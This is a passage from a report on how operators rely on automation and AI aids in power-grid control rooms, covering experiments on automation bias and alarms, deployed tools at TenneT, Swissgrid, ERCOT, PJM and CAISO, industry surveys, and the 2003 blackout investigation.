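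*Understanding Is Key* cites experiments with older automation in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant turned to the automation, though it was unreliable, once they could no longer manage by hand. People may therefore be most likely to use an aid when they have little time to check it.

Ordinary design choices also had large effects in the chemical-plant experiment. The group without colour-coded alarms reacted more slowly than the others and sometimes worked through the wrong procedure first. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none managed to while other alarms were active. A company that adds AI to a poor alarm display may gain less than it would by fixing the display.

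The recordings may also help a control room notice during an emergency that an operator needs help. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used statistical models to identify some measures of behaviour that predict whether someone will respond correctly to an alarm.

### Taking over when automation fails

Mietkiewicz and colleagues' results resemble a pattern already found with older automation. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the system did. The degree is low if an aid only highlights a reading, and high if it diagnoses a fault and carries out the remedy. With more automation, people did better and had a lower workload as long as the system worked, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when the system failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall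 harder.

Few participants in those 18 studies were real operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the prediction with expert operators in a simulator of a complete nuclear control room. The automation was conventional software. They did not find the trade-off.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test. Their objection has some merit, because the theory predicts harm that accompanies a benefit, and an experiment in which more automation brings no benefit provides little evidence about the harm. But the lack of benefit is still informative for a company that expects automation to help experienced crews as much as it helps students. Experiments in full nuclear simulators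 usually involve few crews, so a moderate effect could go undetected.

Slow takeover is also hard to measure in realistic work. In a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment, automation took the plant from cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. To identify when operators had lost track, the researchers looked for drops in awareness and performance, had a process expert record judgements live, and reviewed video, simulator logs and interviews. A laboratory task with one dial and one stopwatch is much easier to analyse, which partly explains why most of the evidence comes from such tasks.

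### Following wrong advice and missing what the aid does not flag

In the classic experiment on missed faults (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants without pilot training flew a simple simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and monitored an automated system that was supposed to detect engine malfunctions. For some participants, the system always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants noticed only about a third of the malfunctions the system missed when its detection rate was constant, but about four fifths when the rate varied.

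Consistent performance therefore seems to have made people less watchful, even when the automation was consistently poor. The effect largely disappeared when participants only had to monitor the system, so inattention caused by other work is a more plausible explanation than a general belief that the automation was perfect. Control-room staff nearly always have several tasks at once, so the multitasking condition, in which participants missed the most, is also the more realistic one.

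Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested how 24 participants in a process-control simulation responded to wrong advice. A conventional automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended remedies, and the researchers recorded which readings each participant looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally checked fewer readings than they needed to. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked the least, though some who checked too little did not follow it.

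*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a newer experiment, found that participants with highly reliable advice accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and trusted the advice more than those with less reliable advice. They were no worse at rejecting wrong advice, so the experiment does not fully confirm the usual view that a more reliable aid makes people accept more of its mistakes. The two groups reported the same workload, although earlier studies had often found that reliable aids reduce it.

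Even when higher reliability does make people check less carefully, total errors can fall. In an invented example, an aid gives wrong advice in 200 of 1,000 decisions and people catch half of its mistakes, leaving 100 wrong decisions. A better aid is wrong only 50 times, but people trust it so much that they catch just 5 of those mistakes, leaving 45 wrong decisions. The company is better off unless the remaining errors are much more serious, but it can no longer count on the human check, which now catches one mistake in ten.

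### False alarms and the 70 per cent threshold

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students steer a cursor while conventional automation helped them monitor a set of gauges. Automation that raised many false alarms harmed their performance more than automation that missed many faults. Missed faults mainly made the students less willing to rely on the system when it gave no alarm. False alarms had the same effect and also made them respond less readily to alarms.

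Professionals do not always react in this way. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible aircraft conflicts at five US air traffic control centres, and classed 45 per cent of them as false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or answered them later. They had often acted before the warning sounded. The study used records of real work with conventional software, not an experiment. Controllers can also see the aircraft on their screens, and false warnings may do more harm where operators cannot check alerts independently.

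Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies of diagnostic automation and estimated that people do better without an aid if its reliability is below about 70 per cent. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a newer experiment on automated aids, cites the threshold as 70 to 75 per cent. It adds that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, possibly because they expect automation to be flawless and react strongly to its first mistakes.

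The threshold is a poor guide for anomaly detectors, because it counts every correct answer equally and faults are common in most experiments. If an aid is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a fault, then 70 per cent of its alarms are correct when half of all cases contain a fault, but only 2.3 per cent are correct when 1 per cent do. A supplier's claim that a detector is well above the threshold would therefore give an operator very little help in deciding whether to respond to its alarms.

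### Explanations and displayed confidence

Many researchers hope that people will catch more mistakes if an aid shows how it works. The nuclear evidence supports this for simple automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found benefits from transparency when automation controlled individual components. A further experiment, with automation that took over the steps of a procedure, did not reproduce these benefits. The second result is more relevant to AI agents that plan and carry out several actions, although the automation tested was not AI.

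In another decision-support experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people used advice more accurately when they could see more about how the system had reached it. Telling them how confident the system was did not help. Confidence displays probably disappoint partly because a model can report high confidence in wrong advice, which makes that advice more persuasive.

Experts can sometimes predict a model's reliability better than the model's own confidence scores do. PNNL's *Want Better AI?* (2023) describes a test in which an algorithm classified 124 events from the eastern US grid as either generator malfunctions or something less important. It was right 85 per cent of the time. Experts spent a few hours studying which kinds of event it got right and wrong, then gave their own confidence scores for its later classifications. Their scores predicted its performance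 better than the algorithm's did, and in some analyses they were twice as accurate.

The experts learned, for example, that many of the errors involved complex power or frequency changes. An operator who knew this would know which recommendations to check first. But the test measured only how well people predicted the algorithm's mistakes, not whether they made better decisions on shift, when they might have much less time.

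*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted correct AI advice and rejected wrong advice. Interventions such as explanations helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The review covers many kinds of task, including education, business and leisure, so these counts cannot be used as the odds of success in a control room, but they show that adding an explanation does not always help.

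Raees and Papangelis also argue against measuring trust instead of behaviour. Someone may trust an aid a lot and accept all its mistakes, or distrust it and still have to use it. If a new tool is often wrong, a questionnaire showing that operators trust it more after an explanation was added may therefore be a bad sign.

### Deciding first and training on failures

Another way to prevent people from simply accepting advice is to make them decide for themselves first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs, in which participants had to wait for the advice or ask for it. The study had 199 participants, and their task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Taken together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants liked them less.

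In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made decisions in several steps, typically giving an answer, seeing the advice and then giving a final answer. Researchers do this mainly to measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind. If every group answers before seeing the advice, the experiment cannot show whether answering first helps.

For energy operators, the main objection to making a separate diagnosis before seeing the model's is the time it takes. An engineer reviewing a transformer can easily write down a judgement before opening the model's score. But in the earlier turbine example, staff had only 5 minutes to spare, so a separate diagnosis that took 6 minutes would make the response too late.

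Training on failures has more direct support. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, some participants saw the aid make mistakes during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen mistakes checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they still did not check everything. The researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk of following wrong advice but may not remove it.

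PNNL is planning something similar for grid operators. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a module in which trainees sort and annotate examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, including false positives. A separate 12-hour course teaches critical thinking through simulated emergencies. In earlier training at four utilities, a trainer paused the simulation to ask operators what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next. Their answers captured only part of their thinking, which focused more on what to do than on describing the grid.

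The new course will therefore also record which screens operators open after an event and compare them with the best sequence. One score divides the number of correct screens by the total of correct, unnecessary and missed screens. Another is the share of correct screens opened in the right order. Suppose the best sequence has five screens and an operator opens six, four of them correct and three of those in the right order. The scores are 4 / (4 + 2 + 1) = 57 per cent and 3 / 4 = 75 per cent. Comparing operators' scores with and without an AI aid could show whether they stop looking at important screens, even if they still reach the right answer.

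### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full simulator. *Novices as models of expert operators* concludes that students can help to identify safety problems related to workload. However, they are not good substitutes for operators in experiments on wrong advice, because a person needs to know the plant to recognise that a recommendation makes no sense. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices.

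Experience could change the results in either direction. Professionals have colleagues to consult and know what normal readings look like, so they should catch more mistakes. But they may also have used an aid for years without seeing it fail, and so check it less. Participants in the chemical-plant experiment had an hour of training and an hour of scenarios. An experiment that short can show whether people misunderstand a new tool, but it can't measure how much skill operators might lose at forecasting demand or diagnosing a turbine by hand after five years of relying on a model.

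Automation also fails far more often in the laboratory than in real operation. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, even the better automation missed one malfunction in eight, or two every ten minutes. The district heating substations in Roelofs and colleagues' study averaged 1.5 fault reports a year, so a detector that missed the same share would miss one fault at each substation about every five years. People who see so few failures probably become less watchful than the participants did, so laboratory results may understate how much operators miss.

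Researchers cannot easily solve this by making failures rarer, because each participant can be surprised by a first failure only once. Suppose 20 per cent of operators follow a wrong recommendation and a new display cuts the share to 10 per cent. An experiment would need about 200 operators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard, whereas the chemical-plant experiment had 23 participants.

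## AI tools in use at grid operators and utilities

Experiments with control-room operators last hours, so evidence about years of reliance on an AI tool has to come from control rooms that use one. Grid operators have published little such evidence so far. They describe what a tool does and how staff received it, but rarely report how often it was wrong.

The stage a tool has reached affects how much its record can show. In production, staff use the tool's output for real decisions. In a trial, they test the tool on real data while the old process continues. In a demonstration, developers show the tool working on examples they have chosen, and no decision depends on its output.

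| Tool | Organisation | Latest known stage | What happens with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | TenneT, Netherlands | Production, in one part of the grid | Operators choose among options |
| Optimizer | Swissgrid, Switzerland | Production since 2025 | Software acts without approval |
| Battery and large-load forecasts | ERCOT, Texas | Production | Staff read the forecasts |
| Price-anomaly detector | ERCOT, Texas | In development in August 2025 | Staff will investigate flagged prices |
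| Genie | California grid operator | Trial in 2025; production in 2026, according to the vendor | Staff review reports and suggestions |
| Search assistant for manuals | PJM, eastern US | Trial in 2024 | Staff read the answers |
| eGridGPT and its alarm tool | US government laboratory | Demonstration | Operators would answer yes or no |

### How GridOptions finds its options

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to plan for congestion, when more power would flow through a line or transformer than it can safely carry. Operators can pay power stations to change their output, but they can sometimes redirect the power at almost no cost by changing the connections inside a substation. The lines in a substation meet at metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins two of them. Opening the coupler splits the lines into two groups,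 which changes the routes power takes through the grid.

There are far too many combinations to explore by hand. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version that covers nine substations in an area where many solar farms want to connect. It works in five steps:

1. Calculate the flows. The software considers arrangements with up to three open couplers. For each period of the next day, it estimates the load on every line, both with all equipment working and after each possible single loss. It discards arrangements in which one loss would cut off part of the grid.
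2. Keep the durable arrangements. The software favours those that stay within safe limits for many hours.
3. Build schedules. A schedule sets the arrangement for each period of the day. The software assigns a cost to heavy loading and to every switching action, then finds the cheapest path through the day. It repeats the search with many different weightings, because an operator may care more about low loading on one day and about little switching on another.
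4. Select a varied shortlist. The software groups similar schedules and keeps about 20 to 30.
5. Check the shortlist. TenneT's usual simulator recalculates the flows with the full equations instead of the fast approximation from the first step.

None of these steps needs machine learning, which Viebahn and colleagues mention only as a way to speed up later versions. The tool is AI in the broader sense of automated search. It has no trained model that could drift, but it depends on day-ahead power forecasts, which are usually imperfect. Viebahn and colleagues therefore want to check each day's schedules against that day's measurements.

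Running all five steps every evening could take unacceptably long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of schedules each day before they could safely use one. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist of schedules. Engineers run the first four steps on many past days, discuss new schedules with the operators and update the list perhaps once a month. Each evening, the software only checks the listed schedules against the next day's forecasts, so it may miss the best schedule for an unusual day.

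*Exact and evolutionary algorithms for sequential multi-objective* (2026) describes a method that finds all the best trade-offs for a highly congested day on TenneT's grid in under three minutes, but operators would still need time to understand the trade-offs.

### What TenneT's operators see and decide

The operator first chooses the day and data version to load. A table then shows each schedule hour by hour, with the heaviest line loading, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above the warning levels. Operators prefer the default schedule, in which all couplers stay closed. If it shows overloads, they compare alternatives, look up the affected lines and open a drawing of the switches they would have to change. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one period of the day.

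The operator decides which schedule to use, if any, and arranges the switching. According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple schedules often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. A line heading for 110 per cent of its limit would fall to between 88 and 99 per cent, but one heading for 130 per cent would still be overloaded. They also report a significant improvement over the schedules operators often consider, but they don't give a figure or say how many days they compared.

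Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average trust score was 69 out of 100.

Only three operators rated workload and usability, and the researchers had picked two of them for their excellent results in the first round. Usability scored 92 out of 100 and workload scored zero, the lowest possible value, so the tasks were probably too easy to reveal much about workload on a difficult evening. The operators were least positive about how well the tool's functions were integrated, which they rated 3 or 4 out of 5. Because the test never included a poor suggestion, it can't show whether operators would notice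 one. The evaluation's lead author works for TenneT and also led the description of the tool, so independent evidence is still missing.

The test recordings show operators spending less time inventing solutions and more time comparing them. Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping it is reasonable with a fixed list, but they then lose their last view of exactly what will change in the substation. Operators now also help review additions to the shortlist and have to make sure they have loaded the right data, since every later screen depends on it.

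TenneT has several reasons to keep the tool advisory. The first version's search does not consider voltage limits or the grid's stability after a sudden disturbance, and it may propose switches that operators cannot control remotely. An operator may also know something that was not in the data when the calculation ran. The tool offers several options with evidence for and against each, because its developers expect operators to examine them more critically than a single recommendation. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written at TenneT, Koster (2025) notes that advice still flows only from the tool to the operator, and also found that operators have to gather information from many separate systems.

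*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at TenneT, calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. Whether it was first depends on what counts as AI and as deployment, because NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, counted 13 transmission operators with partly developed, working tools for the kind of switching problem GridOptions addresses. In a related analysis, NESO found that such tools had not got beyond test environments or limited control-room support, and that none could handle line loading, voltage and stability automatically and accurately at a large scale.

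### From ignored advice to automatic control in Switzerland

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, went further and let its software, the Optimizer, act on its predictions. The Optimizer predicts how far supply and demand will diverge, then selects and activates the cheapest offers of balancing power. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* gives Swissgrid's own account of how this came about.

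The first version was only advisory, and control-room staff hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room, which raised the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an automatic system. Operators now check the results regularly instead of selecting each offer themselves.

On the four levels of autonomy, the Optimizer moved from recommending an action to carrying it out without approval. The other way to solve the original problem was to make the advice quicker to use. Automation saves more time, but operators now see a poor choice only after the software has acted on it. They will also get less practice making the choice themselves, which creates the conditions for the out-of-the-loop problem.

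Steiner says the tool reduces costs and improves predictions but gives no figures for either. The article also doesn't include how often operators intervene. The project team tried to maximise the usage rate, which measures how often staff accepted the advice, not whether the advice was good.

### Forecasts and anomaly detection at ERCOT

In August 2025, ERCOT listed two machine-learning tools in use, one that forecasts battery charge and one that forecasts large flexible loads. The forecasts are updated every hour, and staff see them in a web-based tool they use to analyse market problems.

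The software averages forecasts from seven models. It retrains the models at the start of each day on the previous ten days of data. This lets them adapt quickly to new batteries and customers, but ten mild days contain no examples of a heatwave or a freeze. ERCOT uses an additional neural network for some extreme weather. The table shows the average errors in what ERCOT calls a typical week, apparently for forecasts one hour ahead.

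| Forecast | Whole week | 06:00 to 09:00 | 16:00 to 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 619 MWh (6.2%) | 631 MWh (6.4%) | 429 MWh (4.3%) |
| Large flexible loads | 185 MW (6.6%) | 135 MW (4.8%) | 449 MW (16.0%) |

The large-load forecast was worst in the late afternoon and early evening, when mistakes matter most to the operator on a hot day. The percentages may understate the problem, because ERCOT seems to have measured the errors against a fixed amount rather than actual consumption in each hour. Dividing each large-load error by its percentage gives about 2,800 MW every time. If these customers cut their use well below 2,800 MW on an evening when electricity is expensive, the error is more than 16 per cent of their actual use.

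One week is too short to show how the tools perform in rare conditions, and ERCOT gives no simple baseline for comparison. The current battery charge might already be a fairly good forecast for the next hour. Daily retraining also leaves little time to test a new version before staff see its output, so engineers would have to watch the errors as they occur.

ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect wrong market prices. Most pricing errors come from faulty data entering the software that dispatches power stations. Staff searched for them with fixed rules, which was slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Early results suggested that the new tool would find the causes of errors faster, but ERCOT published no detection or false alarm rate. If it works, staff will spend less time searching and more time deciding which flagged prices are wrong.

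Decision support from language models was still only a possibility. ERCOT reported having incomplete, scattered data and few staff who could build machine-learning tools.

### Projects that PJM did not put into use

Accounts of stalled projects are much rarer, but PJM has published one. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes the work of a volunteer team that PJM set up in 2019, along with other experiments.

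| Project | Result in testing | Why PJM did not put it into regular use |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting power exchanged with neighbouring grids | Very accurate at some connections | No dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it |
| Finding unusual bids in a market that insures against congestion costs | Found outliers | Nobody to watch the results all the time; changes in the data broke the displays; an outlier did not imply wrongdoing |
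| Finding unusual demand at individual points on the grid | Showed a storm moving across an area | Staff could not tell from the results what to do |
| Identifying new equipment from the text of outage tickets | One model balanced false alarms and misses best | Each company's text needed different preparation |

Walter and colleagues do not blame poor accuracy in any of these cases. The exchange forecast would have passed a backtest, but PJM had to end the project because the volunteers' main jobs came first. The storm project detected real anomalies, but this did not help staff respond.

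A fifth project came out of an emergency in 2022. After a windstorm knocked out 16 transmission lines and other equipment, PJM told a utility to cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. PJM's tools and procedures suited a single possible failure that would overload a single piece of equipment, but operators faced ten possible failures and several overloads at once. Researchers developed a method that calculates how much demand to cut and proposes different groups of local lines to disconnect. It passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that operators would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility. The method could therefore save calculation time but add a check during an emergency.

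Models that reach production need continual maintenance because the conditions they were trained on can change. PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4 per cent between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions changed people's habits. Walter and colleagues say it can be hard to decide when a decline in accuracy is serious enough to retrain a model or switch to a backup. Operators also need staff who have time to respond to alarms about falling accuracy.

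PJM had more success with a modest tool, a commercial chatbot loaded with its public manuals and market rules, which a group of staff used for several months to search them. Walter and colleagues judged the answers imperfect but potentially very useful and did not report an error rate. Asking the chatbot instead of an expert colleague saves the expert's time, but the person asking then has to notice a wrong or incomplete answer.

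### Outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is testing language models for reviewing outage requests, which owners of power stations and lines must submit before they take equipment out of service. Staff check that each request is complete and will not endanger the grid. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that engineers compare the request with other records and run simulations, because a single error can cause problems in real time.

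Genie, a tool from the software company OATI, uses several AI agents, which are programs that each handle one part of the work. One reads the request and its free-text notes, using CAISO's dictionary of terms, and flags possible discrepancies. Another searches for similar past outages, and a third writes a nightly report for the reviewers. Staff can also ask questions, such as which requests could limit a certain power route tomorrow. The software retrieves relevant records and procedures, and the language model uses and cites them in its answer. This reduces invented answers, although the search can still miss the right document.

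Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that staff were testing four agents one at a time in July 2025. CAISO had chosen review time as its first measure of success but had not yet established how long a review took without the tool. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the project a pilot.

OATI says Genie has since gone into production. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article by OATI senior vice president Khuhro, reports results that a CAISO adviser presented on a panel at a 2026 engineering conference. According to the article, CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day across the western region where it oversees reliability, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, Genie analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Looking up a procedure takes seconds instead of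 minutes.

These are the vendor's figures, and they don't show how much time CAISO saved. The eight minutes are computing time, about one second per request, while the 40 hours are human time. The saving is the 40 hours minus the time reviewers still need with Genie, but Khuhro does not give that reviewing time. The article also does not report how many faulty requests the software misses or how many sound ones it flags.

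How much time the software saves depends on which checks reviewers stop doing. Suppose that each night 10 of 500 requests contain a serious mistake, and the software flags 9 of them along with 40 sound requests. A reviewer who reads only the 49 flagged requests avoids 90 per cent of the reading but misses one serious mistake a night. Reading all 500 can catch that mistake but saves little time.

An audience member at the panel asked how to test for events that a model misses. The panellists recommended comparing its output with conventional methods, testing each use and each area separately, and keeping people involved as a second check. That check is weaker if reviewers use the nightly report to decide where to look, because they are then less likely to find what the report missed. CAISO could measure how often this happens by having staff fully review a random sample of requests the report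 did not flag.

CAISO already plans to use the time it hopes to save for other work. The American Public Power Association quotes Abdul-Rahman, CAISO's chief technology officer, on the value of "freeing up time for other important tasks". Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan likewise expect engineers to move from repetitive validation to more valuable work. That is a sensible use of skilled staff, but if managers fill all the saved time, reviewers will have none left to question doubtful answers or return to manual review when the tool fails.

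CAISO and OATI both say that the suggestions are advisory and that reviewers make the final decision. The agents have also created new work. OATI consulted more than 200 CAISO staff and built artificial test cases, and operators had to test each agent. Data quality also needs constant attention. Khuhro reports a warning from PNNL that language models can invent types of data that do not exist, and that old or poorly managed data can lead an agent to a wrong answer.

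### eGridGPT and its alarm tool

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory, is developing a language-model assistant for grid operators. *eGridGPT* (2024) presented it as a concept, and *AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) called it a proof of concept. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a later alarm tool, SEA-IT, that keeps sensitive grid data away from outside services by running on the user's own computers.

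NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) illustrates how the alarm tool would work. An operator asks it to check a set of alarms and run simulations. The language model consults the alarm database and the operating instructions, then returns a few findings, each with a proposed action:

- Measurements from many substations have stopped arriving. Restart the data link?
- Lines are overloading. Run the power-flow calculation again?
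- Frequency is falling. Change the output of power stations?

The operator answers yes or no. The tool also predicts higher demand in two hours, warns of a possible energy emergency and finds the relevant procedure.

With the summary, the operator would no longer have to read through a long list of alarms to work out which ones share a cause. But the three questions look alike, even though the actions involved have very different consequences. Restarting a link or repeating a calculation usually does little harm, whereas changing the output of power stations affects the grid at once. The findings may also depend on each other. If measurements are missing, the apparent overload could come from bad data, so the operator needs to check the measurements before relying on the overload finding. To do this, the operator has to go back to the alarm list and raw measurements that the summary was supposed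 to replace.

NLR's demonstration shows that the parts can work together. It does not measure how often the tool groups alarms wrongly, omits an important alarm or proposes a harmful action, so it is not yet evidence that operators would respond faster or better with it.

### Surveys of AI use

NERC surveyed the industry for its 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*. Of the 47 respondents, 38 per cent used AI to predict future events and 11 per cent used it to predict equipment failures. About half thought they would notice if an AI tool gave them a bad answer.

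The survey covers only that time, and its sample was small and the response uneven. Eleven per cent of 47 is five respondents. Even if NERC had drawn the 47 at random, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 23 per cent. Organisations interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer. The question about bad answers measured confidence rather than skill, and self-ratings had failed to show the loss of awareness in the chemical-plant experiment.

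*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), published a few months earlier, surveyed about 110 experts, roughly half from grid operators and utilities. About 35 per cent said that uses such as outage management and planning were high priorities that nobody had yet put into practice. The survey measured opinions about the industry, so its percentages are not comparable with NERC's.

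Newer reporting suggests that adoption has continued but remains uneven. Public Utilities Fortnightly (2025) observed that introducing AI systems at a utility and getting regulatory approval can both take a long time. Wilden (October 2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritise equipment maintenance. Inconsistent results and unauditable outputs were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it and why.

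That is one person's judgement, but the difficulty is easy to see in the tools already in use. To reproduce a forecast that ERCOT's software made last month, an engineer would need that day's version of each model and the data it received. To explain an answer from a language model, a company would need to have kept the question, the retrieved documents and the model version. A GridOptions result is easier to reproduce, because a fixed list of schedules and a standard simulator should give the same result again if TenneT has saved the forecasts and the grid data.

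### Failures and abandoned projects

Companies have more reason to publicise a successful trial than a failed one. Suppose that 20 utilities test similar tools and only the 5 that find them useful describe their experience. A reader would see five successes in five trials, although the true rate was one in four. The reasons PJM gives in its paper for stopping would not appear in any accuracy figure, which suggests that unreported failures are worth knowing about.

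A trial may not lead to regular use, even when the tool is useful. *Why can't utilities innovate?* (Roberts, 2026) describes new grid technology and software as stuck in "pilot purgatory", because every utility would rather be third to adopt something than first. A long list of trials can therefore exaggerate how much operators use AI.

A tool may also do better in a trial than afterwards. During a trial, developers are there to fix problems, managers pay attention and users may be unusually willing to try the tool. Swissgrid added people to the control room to increase use of its tool. Most accounts of working tools come from the operator or the vendor, and none of them shows how often staff accepted a wrong suggestion, missed something the tool had not flagged or had to use a fallback.

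Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports that the state's regulators have begun to examine utilities' use of AI. A compulsory inventory could reveal tools that companies do not publicise. But if it covered only current tools, it would miss abandoned ones, such as a failure detector that a utility stopped using last year.

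## What accident and outage investigations found

Companies rarely publish the errors their tools make in ordinary use, but after a large accident, investigators can read the control-room logs and listen to recorded phone calls. From these they can work out what the software displayed, how the people on shift interpreted it, and what the company had left undone beforehand.

The tools involved in the 2003 North American blackout and a 2010 oil pipeline rupture ran rules and physics equations that engineers had written, not machine learning. During Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, demand forecasts came from models trained on past data, so that case is the closest of the three to the AI tools operators use today.

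Investigations start from disasters and mostly leave out the days when operators explained away the same kind of alarm and were right, so they cannot give a failure rate. Investigators also know how the events ended, so a clue can look much more obvious in their report than it did on a busy shift.

### The control room that lost its alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), that grid was in a reliable condition until 15:05, about an hour before failures began to spread uncontrollably.

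| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The state estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator, fails to give a usable result |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit in northern Ohio shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | The server running FirstEnergy's alarm program fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A major line disconnects while carrying 44% of its rated load |
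| 15:32 | A second line disconnects at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third line disconnects at 93% |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | A fourth, heavily overloaded line disconnects and the cascade starts |

The alarm program stalled while processing a single alarm, and new readings piled up behind it. When the server failed, the system moved the stalled program to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. IT staff received automatic messages about both failures. At 15:08 they restarted the first server, saw all the expected programs running and thought they had solved the problem. The alarm program was among them, but it was frozen. IT staff did not check with the operators whether alarms were arriving, and there is no sign that they had told the operators about the server failures.

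The rest of the energy management system continued to collect correct readings. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds, but operators could still have checked them manually for changes. They did not know they needed to, because the system was not set up to alert them when its alarms failed.

Others warned the FirstEnergy operators that something was wrong. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called about a line that had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier, but the operator who took the call had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A nuclear plant, MISO and PJM called later. In a form of automation bias, the operators trusted their own outdated picture of the grid over what the callers told them.

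Some of FirstEnergy's failures began long before that afternoon. The first three lines to fail were operating within their ratings but touched trees that the company had let grow too tall. Working alarms would not have prevented this. The company also did not routinely simulate the loss of further lines or generators, and did not do so after losing the generating unit at 13:31. Its alarm program had failed before, and it had already decided to replace the system, which had last received a major update in 1998.

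The alarm failure mainly left the operators with less time to act. By about 15:46, when the companies involved had begun to understand the danger, the only remaining option was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2 per cent of the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually affected. Even that may have been too late. With working alarms, the operators would have known about the first line failure 41 minutes earlier.

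### The state estimator that nobody switched back on

MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, monitored the wider region and could warn the utility of dangers it had missed. MISO's state estimator failed at 12:15 because it still had a disconnected line marked as in service. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good result by 13:00. To find the fault, the analyst had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, and went to lunch without switching it back on.

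Staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then a second line, in southern Ohio, had also disconnected without its status being updated in the program, and the calculation failed again. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption, until the operator phoned PJM and learned that the line was out. The tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

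The southern line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It mattered only because one wrong input about it stopped MISO from simulating what would happen if FirstEnergy lost another line. MISO did receive signals that circuit breakers had opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals. They learned of the 15:05 line failure that evening.

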